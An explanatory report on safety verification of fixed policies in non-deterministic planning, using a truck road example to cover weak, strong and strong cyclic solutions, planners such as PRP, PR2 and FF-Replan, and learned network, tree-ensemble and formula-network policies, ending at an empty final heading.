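# Reaching unsafe states under a fixed policy in non-deterministic planning: how policy verification differs from plan finding

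## Plans, policies and uncertain outcomes: the basic terms

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out, from a model of an environment, what an agent such as a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software should do to reach a goal. In classical planning, the oldest form of the problem, every action has exactly one result and the agent knows where it starts, so a list of actions is enough. An environment is non-deterministic when the same action in the same situation can have different results and the agent cannot control which one occurs. For example, a robot's gripper may fail to pick up a part, or a driver may go round the block and find no parking space. Planners for such environments usually produce a policy instead of a list. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet.

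Policy verification starts with an existing policy, now often one produced by machine learning. Given this policy, a model of the environment and a definition of unsafe states, the verifier determines whether any combination of outcomes could lead the agent to an unsafe state. It does not look for a better policy. Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, attribute the difficulty of verification to having to reason about large parts of the environment and the policy at the same time.

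Planning and verification share most of their vocabulary, though not all researchers use it the same way. A small example helps clarify the terms.

### The road example

A truck has to get from a depot to a town. It drives to a junction, where the driver can take the short road over the hill or the longer one through the valley. The hill road is icy, so the truck either gets across or goes into a slide. In a slide, the driver can steer or brake. The valley road has no ice, but traffic sometimes stops there, so trying to drive on may leave the truck where it was.

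| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | drive | junction |
| Depot | wait | depot |
| Junction | hill | town, slide |
| Junction | valley | valley road |
| Slide | steer | town, ditch |
| Slide | brake | junction, ditch |
| Valley road | drive | town, valley road |
| Town (goal) | none | the run ends |
| Ditch (unsafe) | none | the run ends |

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) tests policies on a larger version of this truck example. The truck moves along a line, changes its speed by one unit at a time and must not run past either end. Accelerating and slowing down can both fail, and packages can fall off while the truck is moving.

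### States, actions and outcomes

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the road example, the truck's position is the whole description, so there are six states. If the truck could run out of fuel, the state would also have to include the fuel level, because the possible outcomes of "drive" would depend on it.

Only some actions are applicable in a given state. For example, the driver can steer in a slide but not at the depot. We write A(*s*) for the set of actions applicable in state *s*. For each applicable action *a*, the transition function T(*s*, *a*) gives the set of states that may come next. For example, T(junction, hill) = {town, slide}, and the environment, not the driver, determines which of the two occurs. T(depot, drive) = {junction} has only one member, so "drive" is deterministic at the depot. T(*s*, *a*) is never empty, because an applicable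 action always leads to some state, possibly the same one.

T(*s*, *a*) contains no probabilities. A Markov decision process, the standard probabilistic model of sequential decisions, assigns a probability to every possible next state, and Sardiña (2025), in *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, describes the non-deterministic model as its "logical" counterpart. Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, explains that probabilities may be left out because they are unknown or because someone wants a policy that works for every outcome, including the rare ones. For example, T(slide, steer) is {town, ditch} whether steering out of a slide ends in the ditch one time in ten or one time in a million.

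A problem also needs starting states, a goal and an unsafety condition. Each is a test that a state passes or fails. Here the truck starts at the depot, the town is the goal and the ditch is the unsafe state. In bigger models, a short condition can cover an enormous number of states. In one benchmark from *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), a truck carries packages over a bridge. Every state in which the truck is on the bridge with too heavy a load is unsafe, wherever the other packages are.

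In the road example, reaching either the town or the ditch ends the run. Ending the run at the goal is a modelling decision, and the literature varies on it. Schubert and Höller count an unsafe state only if the agent can reach it without first passing through a goal state. The safety property that Vinzent and colleagues use doesn't mention a goal, so a crash after a successful delivery would count. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, remove the goal from the problem by giving each goal state an action that loops back to it, so that an agent that has arrived can stay there forever. The choice makes no difference for the truck, because no action leaves the town.

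The word "unsafe" is more confusing because its meaning varies between works. In this report, an unsafe state is one where failure has already happened, such as the truck being in the ditch. Schmalz and Jain call that a fail state and use "unsafe" for any state from which no policy can guarantee to avoid failure. By their definition, a sliding truck is also in an unsafe state, even though it is still on the road, because neither steering nor braking is guaranteed to keep it out of the ditch. Nau's presentation slides use "safe" in another sense, for a policy that always leaves some way to reach the goal.

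### Plans, policies and runs

A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as "drive, then hill". A policy is a function, usually written π, that maps each state *s* to the action π(*s*) to take there. As Nau describes it, an agent using a policy observes the current state, performs the action the policy gives for it, and repeats this until the policy gives no action. Three policies for the truck will come up repeatedly.

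- The hill policy drives at the depot, takes the hill at the junction and steers in a slide.
- The valley policy drives at the depot, takes the valley at the junction and drives on the valley road.
- The waiting policy waits at the depot, and so never leaves it.

None of the three policies covers every state. The valley policy has no entry for the slide, but it doesn't need one if the truck starts at the depot, because the truck then never goes near the hill. Many definitions therefore let a policy be a partial function, which assigns actions to only some states. A neural network produces an output for any input, so it has no such gaps, but it can select an action that is not applicable, like steering at the depot in the truck example. Jain and colleagues exclude this by definition, while Vinzent and colleagues allow it and let the execution stop at that point. They treat a policy that gets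 stuck as a separate problem, known as deadlock, and note that checking for it would make their computations considerably more complex.

A policy of this sort depends only on the present state. *FONDANT* (2026), a paper on planning algorithms, starts from a more general kind of policy, which uses the whole history to choose the next action, and treats policies over states as a special case. Nau illustrates the difference with an instruction to try a door twice and go to another door if it stays shut. The state is the same after the first failure as after the second, but the instruction calls for different actions. A modeller can handle this by adding the number of attempts to the state, which increases the number of states.

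A run is a sequence of states and actions that can occur when an agent follows a policy. The waiting policy has a single run, which never ends: depot, wait, depot, wait, and so on. The shortest complete run of the valley policy is depot, drive, junction, valley, valley road, drive, town. Another run has one delay on the valley road, another has two, and in another the traffic never clears and the truck stays on the valley road forever. The definitions so far allow this last run. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) classifies policies partly by how they deal with such loops.

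A policy graph represents all the runs of a policy, even when there are infinitely many. It contains only the states and transitions that remain when the full graph is restricted to the actions the policy specifies, with all their outcomes. Under the hill policy, the arrow from the junction to the valley road disappears, and so do both arrows for braking. Both arrows for "hill" stay, because the policy determines only the action and the environment determines its outcome. The waiting policy keeps one of the example's eleven arrows, the loop at the depot. Every run is a walk through the policy graph, so checking whether a policy can reach an unsafe state means checking whether the graph contains a path to one.

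### How models are written down

For six states a table is enough. For anything of practical size, modellers describe states by variables and describe actions by their effects on those variables, without ever writing out the graph. In the format of Vinzent and colleagues, which Schubert and Höller also use, the variables are integers with a smallest and a largest value, and the building block is an operator with a label, a guard and an update. The label is the name of the action. The guard is a condition that must hold for the operator to apply, and the update gives the variables' new values. With one variable, *place*, the action "drive" needs three operators:

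| Label | Guard | Update |
|---|---|---|
| drive | *place* = depot | *place* := junction |
| drive | *place* = valley road | *place* := town |
| drive | *place* = valley road | no change |

The first two rows have different guards, so "drive" does different things in different places. The last two have the same guard, so both apply on the valley road, and this overlap makes the action non-deterministic. Other authors write the same information differently. Schmalz and Jain give each action one guard and several updates, one for each outcome, while *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) treats a non-deterministic action as a set of deterministic actions with the same preconditions. None of these formats is compact in every case. As Nau points out, an action that can cause any combination of *k* separate effects needs 2<sup>*k*</sup> outcomes.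 For example, if driving over a bump can shake off any combination of ten packages, the action needs 1,024 updates.

But the saving is usually very large. Suppose the truck has a fuel gauge with 100 levels and there are ten packages, each either on board or at one of the six places. The eleven operators for moving and waiting need only small changes to account for fuel. Loading and unloading add two operators per package, because a single guard can require that the package and the truck be in the same place. These 31 operators fit on a page, while the number of states is 6 × 100 × 7<sup>10</sup>, or about 169 billion.

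The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Policy-Space Search* (2024) notes that *n* true-or-false facts give 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and integer variables increase the number further. Schmalz and Jain work with models of up to 80 integer variables bounded by 70. If each of the 80 variables can take 70 values, there are more than 10<sup>147</sup> states. In their experiments, an algorithm that begins by listing the fail states ran out of memory during that step.

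Fixing a policy removes every state it never reaches from the graph, but the remaining graph is often still too large. Vinzent and colleagues tried running each policy from every starting state and recording every state it could enter. This took less than a second per policy on a small racing-car problem. On all their other problems, including a sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles and block-stacking with six or eight blocks, it used up the four gigabytes of memory they allowed. Four gigabytes is not much, and a machine with more memory could handle somewhat larger problems, but the number of states doubles with each fact added to the model, so adding memory soon stops being enough.

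### Three kinds of uncertainty

In the road example, outcomes are uncertain. The environment resolves this uncertainty anew at each step, and the agent sees the result before it acts again.

The starting state can also be uncertain, even when every action is deterministic. In the racing-car problem, Vinzent and colleagues let the car start in any of 1,000 randomly chosen states but gave every action a single, certain result. They deliberately left out the slippery version of the track because, if any action can fail, all of them can fail in a row, and a crash is always possible whatever the policy does. Their block-stacking problems have both kinds of uncertainty. The starting condition fixes only part of the order in which the blocks are stacked, and moving a block may fail.

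A verifier has to cover every permitted starting state. If the truck might also start in a slide, the valley policy would need an entry for the slide, and the verifier would have to examine every state that entry could lead to.

Lastly, the agent may be unable to tell what state it is in, as when a driver in thick fog does not know whether the truck has reached the junction. In the extreme case, the agent observes nothing while it acts, so it cannot use a policy over states. This is the setting of conformant planning, which Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, describe as the search for a sequence of actions guaranteed to achieve the goal despite the non-determinism.

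Full observation means that the agent knows the exact state before every action, including the state it starts in. The person who writes the policy may still not know the starting state. Someone who writes a policy for the truck on Monday may have no idea where the truck will be on Friday, but the driver on Friday can find out by looking out of the window. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) opens with the remark that planning domains are rarely fully observable. This report nevertheless assumes full observation until the section on hidden information, so the driver always knows whether the truck is sliding.

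## Why a sequence of actions is not enough

The shortest plan for the truck is "drive, hill". The plan works if the truck gets over the hill. If the truck slides, the driver has already carried out both actions, and the plan does not include steering or braking. Extending the plan to "drive, hill, steer" gives the driver something to do in a slide but does not solve the problem, because steering may still end in the ditch.

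In the valley, a fixed list fails for a different reason. The traffic can stop the truck any number of times, so no finite list is guaranteed to be long enough. "Drive, valley, drive" reaches the town only if the traffic is moving at the first attempt, and a list with ten attempts fails if the traffic clears only at the eleventh. The valley policy covers any number of attempts with a single entry.

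Uncertainty about the starting state can make a list of actions fail even when every action is deterministic. Suppose the ice has melted, so the hill road always leads to the town, but the truck may start either at the depot or at the junction. From the depot the driver needs "drive, hill", and from the junction just "hill". No list works for both, because the depot and the junction have no applicable action in common, so any first action is impossible in at least one of them. A policy with an entry for each place works from either start.

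Some problems allow a fixed list despite such uncertainty. If the driver could "return to depot" from either place, then "return to depot, drive, hill" would always work, because the first action removes the uncertainty. Cimatti and Roveri's conformant planning searches for such lists, but they don't always exist. In the Canadian Traveller's Problem, a traveller has a road map but doesn't know which roads the weather has closed. *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler’s Problem* describes this problem as fully deterministic apart from the uncertain initial state. The traveller still needs a policy, because the best road to take depends on which roads turn out to be open.

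### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

Having a policy doesn't mean reaching the goal. Cimatti and colleagues distinguish three classes of solution by how firmly they secure it:

- A weak solution has at least one run that reaches the goal.
- A strong solution reaches the goal in every run.
- A strong cyclic solution may go round in loops, but the goal stays reachable from every state the policy can enter.

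Every strong solution is also strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic solution is also weak. Cimatti and colleagues describe strong cyclic solutions as iterative trial and error, in which a run always has a possibility of ending and ends only at the goal. In *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999), Daniele, Traverso and Vardi had earlier expressed this idea in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

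A strong cyclic policy relies on fairness, the assumption that an action repeated forever in one state produces each of its outcomes infinitely often. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* define strong cyclic policies as those whose every fair run reaches the goal. This agrees with the definition that the goal can be reached from every state the policy can lead to. Suppose a fair run of a policy that meets this second definition never reached the goal. Since there are finitely many states, the run would visit at least one of them infinitely often. The policy takes the same action there each time, so by fairness every outcome would occur infinitely often, including one that is a step nearer to the goal. The run would then visit that nearer state infinitely often too, and repeating the argument finitely many times shows that the run reaches the goal, a contradiction.

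The road example has eight policies, because the depot, the junction and the slide each offer two actions and the valley road offers one.

| At the depot | At the junction | In a slide | Runs from the depot | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive | hill | steer | town, or a slide and then town or ditch | weak |
| drive | hill | brake | town, or a slide and then junction or ditch | weak |
| drive | valley | steer | town, after any number of delays | strong cyclic |
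| drive | valley | brake | town, after any number of delays | strong cyclic |
| wait | hill or valley | steer or brake | depot forever | none |

The last row stands for four policies. Four of the eight policies are weak solutions, including the two strong cyclic ones. The two strong cyclic policies are the two ways of completing the valley policy, and they differ only in the action they assign to the slide, which neither ever enters.

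Fairness does not improve the policy that takes the hill and brakes. Braking may bring the truck back to the junction, where the policy sends it over the hill again. Under fairness this loop must eventually end, but it can end in the ditch as well as in the town.

None of the eight is a strong solution, and a short backward search confirms this without listing them. Nau's slides describe the search, which starts with the set *S* of goal states and adds every state *s* that has an action *a* with T(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that all the action's outcomes are already in *S*. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. Here *S* starts as {town}. Three actions can lead to the town: taking the hill, steering out of a slide, and driving on the valley road. Each can also lead to a state outside *S*, so the search adds nothing and stops.

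How much the missing guarantee matters depends on the environment. If the traffic clears with probability 0.1 at each attempt, independently of earlier attempts, the truck will still be on the valley road after 50 attempts in about 1 of every 200 trips, and the chance of waiting forever is zero. But if the traffic has stopped because a bridge has collapsed, trying again will never help. The model is then wrong and needs a separate state for the collapsed bridge.

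The names of these classes vary a little. *Safe-Planner* (Mokhtari, Sathya and colleagues, 2021) uses "strong" for both of the guaranteed kinds and calls the strict one acyclic. That name fits because such a solution can never return to a state it has left. If it could, the environment could make it do so again and again. The strict kind therefore also limits the number of steps to the goal, which a strong cyclic solution does not.

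### Building a policy out of ordinary plans

A problem with 100 states and two actions in each has 2<sup>100</sup> policies, too many for a planner to check one by one. The most common approach uses fast planners built for deterministic problems. It starts with the all-outcomes determinization, which turns every outcome into a separate deterministic action. "Hill" becomes two actions, one that takes the truck to the town and one that puts it into a slide, as if the driver could choose between them. Any plan for this version is a weak solution to the real problem, because it works if the same outcomes occur.

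Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2012), in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance*, built the planner PRP around this idea. PRP takes a weak plan, looks for outcomes that the plan does not handle, and plans again from each of them. When it meets a dead end, here meaning a state from which no strong cyclic policy exists, it records which choices could lead there, forbids them and starts over. On the road example it would need three passes:

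1. The shortest plan is "drive, hill", with the outcome that leads to the town. This leaves the slide unhandled. From the slide, the shortest plan is to steer to the town, which leaves the ditch. The ditch has no way out, so PRP forbids steering and braking in a slide, since either can end there.
2. The shortest plan is still "drive, hill". This time PRP finds no permitted action in the slide, so the slide is a dead end too, and PRP forbids the hill road at the junction.
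3. The only plan left is "drive, valley, drive". Its one unhandled outcome leaves the truck on the valley road, where the policy already has an action. The policy is complete, and it is strong cyclic.

PRP forbids a choice if even one of its possible outcomes is bad, however unlikely. The procedure always finishes, because there are only finitely many choices to forbid, and it finds a strong cyclic policy whenever one exists. A dead end does not have to be an unsafe state. If the truck could drive into a yard but never get out, the yard would be a dead end even though nothing had crashed.

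Finding dead ends one at a time would take too long in a large problem, so PRP generalises each one. It drops facts from the dead end's description as long as a simplified check still shows that the goal is unreachable. Muise and colleagues illustrate this with the triangle tireworld, in which a car crosses a triangular road map, any drive may cause a flat tyre, and only some places have a spare. A car with a flat tyre and no spare is stuck wherever the other spares are, so PRP removes the other spares from the description, which then covers very many states. The direct route is short but risky, while the route round the edge always has a spare available. PRP solved problem 35 of the series in about 25 minutes. The previous record was problem 17, which PRP solved in 18.5 seconds.

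The same researchers later rebuilt the planner as PR2, and *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) describes several changes. PR2 checks each new weak plan for side outcomes that lead straight to a dead end before adding it to the policy. In the road example, it would detect the ditch as soon as it planned to steer. A heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance to the goal, guides the classical planner's search. PR2 also raises this estimate when the route relies on actions that it may have to forbid.

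Muise and colleagues compared PR2 with four other planners on 800 problems from 18 domains, taken from the papers on those planners. Each planner had one hour and four gigabytes of memory per problem. The domains contained between 8 and 190 problems each, so the researchers scored each domain by the fraction of its problems solved, for a maximum total of 18.

| Planner | Score out of 18 |
|---|---|
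| PR2 | 17.75 |
| PRP | 13.65 |
| Paladinus | 11.34 |
| MyND | 10.33 |
| FOND-SAT | 8.23 |

PRP solved only five problems that PR2 did not. When Muise and colleagues switched off PR2's new features one at a time, removing the adjusted heuristic lowered its score the most, by 2.8 points. They had excluded the ten problems known to have no strong cyclic solution, so the scores measure how well the planners find policies and give little evidence of how well they recognise when none exists.

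### Replanning after a surprise

Instead of preparing for surprises, the agent can follow an ordinary plan until something unexpected happens, then make a new plan from its current state. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes in detail a planner of the same name that does this using FF, a fast classical planner. FF-Replan won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, against entrants that mostly reasoned about probabilities explicitly. The winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version used the all-outcomes determinization.

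In the competition, a planner had up to 30 trials per problem. Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version on the same problems, and the results show where replanning works.

| Problem | Can the agent get stuck for good? | Successes in 30 trials, most likely outcome only | Successes in 30 trials, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with flat tyres, roadside help available | no | 30 | 30 |
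| Driving with flat tyres, no help available | yes | 7 | 7 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | yes | 3 | 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky double move | yes | 0 | 11 |
| Air travel in which each step usually needs many attempts | no | 0 | 30 |

The first two rows describe nearly the same task. With roadside help, a flat tyre only causes a delay, and the replanner always recovers. Without it, once a tyre goes flat in a place with no spare, it is too late to replan. The problem was solvable, since another entrant succeeded in all 30 trials. The last row shows a weakness specific to the winning version. Each attempt at a step of the journey is very unlikely to complete it, so if a planner keeps only the most likely outcome, its model contains no way to finish the journey.

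For the truck, both versions would choose the hill, assuming that getting across is more likely than sliding, because "drive, hill" is the shortest plan. If the truck slid, they would replan and steer, but no plan leads from the ditch to the goal. FF-Replan with all outcomes takes an action only if some possible sequence of outcomes leads from it to the goal, and the hill meets this condition because the truck might get across.

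The version with all outcomes did better on the nine domains of the 2006 competition than these results suggest, coming first in five, including three in which the agent can get stuck. Yoon and colleagues attribute much of this success to the problems. Many of the tyre problems did not require a careful choice of route, and the planner seems to have been lucky on those that did. Yoon and colleagues suggest that future organisers test problems with a replanner while designing them, to make sure it does badly.

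Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems have this property and called them "probabilistically interesting". According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it follows. The problem must also have a dead end, in the ordinary sense of a state with no path to the goal, and avoiding it must be non-trivial: at some point on the way to the goal, such as the junction in the road example, two actions both leave a chance of success, but one carries a higher risk of the dead end.

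Little and Thiebaux give the example of a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, which always works, or climb down without the ladder, which takes fewer steps but ends in a fatal fall 40 percent of the time. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action will climb, because its model omits the fall. A planner that keeps all outcomes but minimises the number of steps will also climb.

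One method chooses correctly here. It gives each outcome a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely outcomes have high costs. Climbing then has a cost of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and calling for help has a cost of 0. But this method can fail too. In the truck example, suppose the hill crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 and the valley traffic moves with probability 0.5 at each attempt. The hill has a cost of about 0.11 and the valley about 0.69, so the planner takes the hill. The cost depends only on how likely one particular run is, not on what happens in the other runs, so the method treats a traffic delay as if it were as bad as a crash.

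The same optimism slows down planners that prepare everything in advance. Mokhtari and colleagues call a weak plan misleading if it cannot be part of a guaranteed solution but is so short that the planner is likely to find it first. PRP needed two passes to get rid of one such plan, "Drive, hill", and some problems contain exponentially many. Their own planner, Safe-Planner, works through many deterministic versions of the problem, in which each action has a single outcome. The road example has four actions with two outcomes each, so it has 16 of these versions. In some of them, the hill always causes a slide and steering always ends in the ditch, so the planner can reach the town only through the valley.

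Some problems need the all-outcomes version, so Safe-Planner includes it but tries it last. In an example from Mokhtari and colleagues, the only action makes either *x* or *y* true, and the goal is for both to be true. Repeating the action eventually reaches the goal, but no version that keeps only one outcome of the action contains a plan.

On four domains with many misleading plans, Safe-Planner solved 194 of 195 problems within half an hour each, and PRP solved 67. On the triangle tireworld, however, Safe-Planner solved only 3 of 40 problems, and PRP solved them all. Mokhtari and colleagues picked the better of two orderings for Safe-Planner on each domain, which inflates its totals somewhat. They attributed PRP's poor results on the first four domains to the all-outcomes determinization, but later results for PR2 suggest that this was only part of the explanation. PR2 uses the same determinization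 and solved every problem in its versions of those four domains, which account for 2.86 of the 4.1 points by which it beat PRP.

### Storing a reaction for every situation

Researchers argued about whether policies were practical long before these planners existed. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, wrote that a robot that follows a plan without checking that its actions are having their intended effects is acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a universal plan, which gives a reaction for every situation. One universal plan therefore compactly represents every classical plan, and the environment's behaviour determines which part the robot carries out. His thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989),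 contrasts this with committing to one future course of events.

In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg objected that universal plans would be far too big. A counting argument shows the difficulty. *n* true-or-false facts allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. If each state offers two actions, there are 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> different policies. A description of *L* bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>*L*</sup> policies, so most policies need about 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits under any encoding. With 40 facts that is about 137 gigabytes, and each additional fact doubles the size.

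However, this argument is about most policies, and most policies are arbitrary tables that nobody would want. A useful policy has regularities. In the truck model with ten packages, as before, but no fuel gauge, the junction alone corresponds to 282 million states. A driver who only has to reach the town can use a single rule for all of them, "at the junction, take the valley".

PRP finds such rules automatically by working backwards from the goal through a weak plan. At each action, it removes from the condition whatever the action's intended outcome brings about and adds whatever the action requires. Any fact that never enters the condition is irrelevant, so the rule leaves it out. Muise and colleagues tested this on block-stacking problems to which they added between one and five irrelevant facts that every action flipped at random. Out of 150 problems, PRP solved 130 with its shortened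 conditions and 85 when its rules had to list the complete state. The remaining 20 were too large to load. Muise and colleagues also proved that the saving can be exponential, but if every fact matters to every decision, the rules are as long as the states.

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) attributes the general difficulty to requiring a universal plan to be both small and fast. Dropping either requirement makes a complete universal plan trivial to construct. A table with one entry per state is enough if size is unlimited, and if time is unlimited, the agent can store only the problem description and run a planner in every state it reaches. An agent that replans at every step is therefore also following a policy, one that is very compact but slow to produce each action. A neural network with a fixed number of weights is a policy that is both compact and fast, but it may give bad actions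 in some states.

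## How policies are learned, and what training leaves unguaranteed

PRP and PR2 compute a policy by reasoning about the model. Machine learning instead adjusts a function until its decisions earn high rewards in simulation or resemble those of a teacher. One reason to learn a policy is that planning models can have very many states. Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, tested learned policies on 26 problems, the largest with at least 10<sup>45</sup> states. A learner can work on such a problem by simulating runs, which involves only one state at a time.

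Speed is another reason to learn a policy, since a single call to a neural network gives the next action, as Vinzent and colleagues point out. A policy can also serve many tasks. Three of the 26 problems come from a logistics application at Airbus, in which aeroplane parts arrive in varying order and a factory requests them one by one. The factory needs one policy for all these orderings, and can spend a long time training it because the policy will be used for years.

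### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, usually in a simulator, and receives numerical rewards. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a score Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. The score estimates the total reward if the agent takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with rewards discounted by a fixed factor for each step of delay.

For the truck, let the town be worth 1, let the ditch be worth −*c*, and let the factor be 0.9. The value V(*s*) of any other state is the highest score among its actions. Q-learning then repeats four steps:

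1. Choose an action in the current state *s*, usually the one with the highest score but sometimes a random one, so that the alternatives also get a trial.
2. Carry out the action *a* and observe the next state *s′*.
3. Update the score: Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α(0.9 V(*s′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)).
4. Continue from *s′*, or start a new trip if the run has ended.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far each new observation moves the score. In problems with rewards at intermediate steps, the update also adds the reward for the current step.

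Suppose α is 0.5 and all scores start at 0. If the first trip is "drive, hill" and the truck gets across, the score of the hill rises to 0.45. The score of "drive" at the depot stays at 0, because the junction was still worth 0 when the truck arrived there. On the second trip the junction is worth 0.45, so the score of "drive" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.20. Repeated trips in this way raise the scores of actions further and further back from the goal.

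The learner works without the transition function or the probabilities. Scores stored in a table still converge to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers α at a suitable rate. No computer can hold a table for 10<sup>45</sup> states, so a neural network computes the scores instead, and training adjusts its weights to move the scores toward the same targets. The convergence guarantee does not hold for networks in general, because changing the weights to correct the score in one state also changes the scores in others.

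Q-learning can also fail to produce a useful policy. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) had this trouble with the problem in which a truck carries packages over a bridge, so they wrote a policy by hand and trained a network to copy it.

### Learning from a teacher

Copying of this kind is imitation learning, which the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The teacher may be a person, a planner or another policy. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues used neural networks as teachers for policies made of decision trees, which are easier to verify. For most of their problems, they proceeded as follows:

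1. They ran the teacher from 5,000 random starting states and recorded every state it visited, together with its scores for the actions.
2. They fitted many tree policies to these records, varying the number and depth of the trees.
3. They ran each candidate from 10,000 random starting states and discarded any that reached an unsafe state.
4. From the rest, they kept the policy with the highest average reward, and preferred smaller policies in a tie.

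The students chose the same action as their teachers in nearly every state tested, except in some versions of the Airbus problem.

Close agreement with the teacher on recorded states is weak evidence of agreement on other states. Suppose the truck's teacher always takes the valley. The records contain the depot, the junction and the valley road, but never a slide. If the student mistakenly takes the hill just once, it may meet a slide, for which it has no example to follow. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, describe imitation learning as highly sensitive to shifts between the situations in training and those in use, including shifts that the learned policy itself causes.

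A student can also turn out safer than its teacher by accident. In a robot navigation problem, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained tree policies to imitate a network that sometimes drove the robot into a wall. The trees turned the robot away at the last step, and verification proved them safe. The researchers call this a coincidence, since nothing in the trees' training rewarded them for differing from the network.

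### Networks, trees and formulas

Most learned policies in this field score the actions and take the one with the highest score. They differ in how they compute the scores.

A feed-forward neural network passes the state variables through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative results with 0. The last layer has one output per action. Suppose the truck's state also included the amount of ice on the hill, *x*, from 0 to 10. A network with one hidden neuron, *h* = max(0, *x* − 3), could give the hill a score of 5 − *h* and the valley a constant score of 3. The truck would take the hill whenever *x* is below 5. Real policies have many neurons, each of which can be zero or positive, so their combined behaviour is hard to analyse.

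A tree-ensemble policy adds up scores from several decision trees. Each tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold until it arrives at a leaf, which holds one number per action. Schubert and Höller give an example with three trees, two actions and the state *v*<sub>1</sub> = 4, *v*<sub>2</sub> = 7, *v*<sub>3</sub> = 2:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 6 | 1 |
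| Tree 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Tree 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 12 | 14 |

The policy takes the second action, although the first tree alone would have chosen the other. This tree gives the scores 6 and 1 to every state in which *v*<sub>1</sub> is at least 3, *v*<sub>2</sub> is at least 4 and *v*<sub>3</sub> is below 3. States that reach the same leaf in every tree get the same scores, so a verifier can handle them together.

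A formula neural network has the layered structure of an ordinary network, but its hidden neurons compute logical formulas. The first layer turns the state into true-or-false facts. Each hidden neuron then combines some of these facts with AND or with OR, and a final layer calculates the scores:

score<sub>*a*</sub>(*s*) = *b*<sub>*a*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *W*<sub>*a*,*i*</sub> φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*)

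Here φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is 1 if formula *i* is true in state *s* and 0 otherwise, and *b*<sub>*a*</sub> and *W*<sub>*a*,*i*</sub> are learned numbers. For the truck, φ could be "at the junction AND ice at least 5". If the hill always scores 2 and the valley scores 1 + 3φ, the policy makes the same choices at the junction as the small network above. Logical outputs jump between 0 and 1, so training uses smooth approximations of AND and OR to calculate how to change the weights.

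Putrich and colleagues trained such networks to imitate neural teachers on their 26 problems. Some students learned only which action the teacher chose, while others learned all the teacher's scores. Verification was limited to 24 hours per policy.

| Policy | Runs reaching the goal | Runs reaching an unsafe state | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
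| Formula network, trained on choices | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network, trained on scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The formula networks were easier to verify. The largest improvement cut verification time from over six hours for the teacher to 43 seconds for the student. The comparison favours the students somewhat, because Putrich and colleagues trained several for each problem and kept the one with the best verification result.

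Training on scores reproduced safe behaviour better than training on choices, probably because a very low score conveys how bad a dangerous action is. On the package problem, a student trained this way was safe even though its teacher was not. But formula networks could not always reproduce the scores accurately, and on some problems these students reached the goal far less often than their teachers.

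The choice of facts in the first layer also affected the size of the formulas. In the networks trained on choices, the average formula had 47 terms when the layer used one fact for every value of every variable, and 6 when it used only the conditions that already appear in the model, such as *y* ≤ 5 or *x* = *y* + 1.

All three kinds of policy can give the highest score to an action that the current state does not allow. Suppose a network at the depot gives steering a score of 5, driving 3 and waiting 1. Applicability filtering restricts the choice to A(*s*), the actions applicable in state *s*:

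π(*s*) = argmax<sub>*a* ∈ A(*s*)</sub> score<sub>*a*</sub>(*s*)

"Argmax" means the action with the highest score. The truck drives with the filter, which rules out only impossible actions, but is stuck at the depot without it. The two versions are different policies, so a safety proof for one does not cover the other. The version that gets stuck is safe because it never goes near the ditch. The filter does not check what an action may lead to, so it does not keep the truck off the hill.

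### Why a reward is not a safety guarantee

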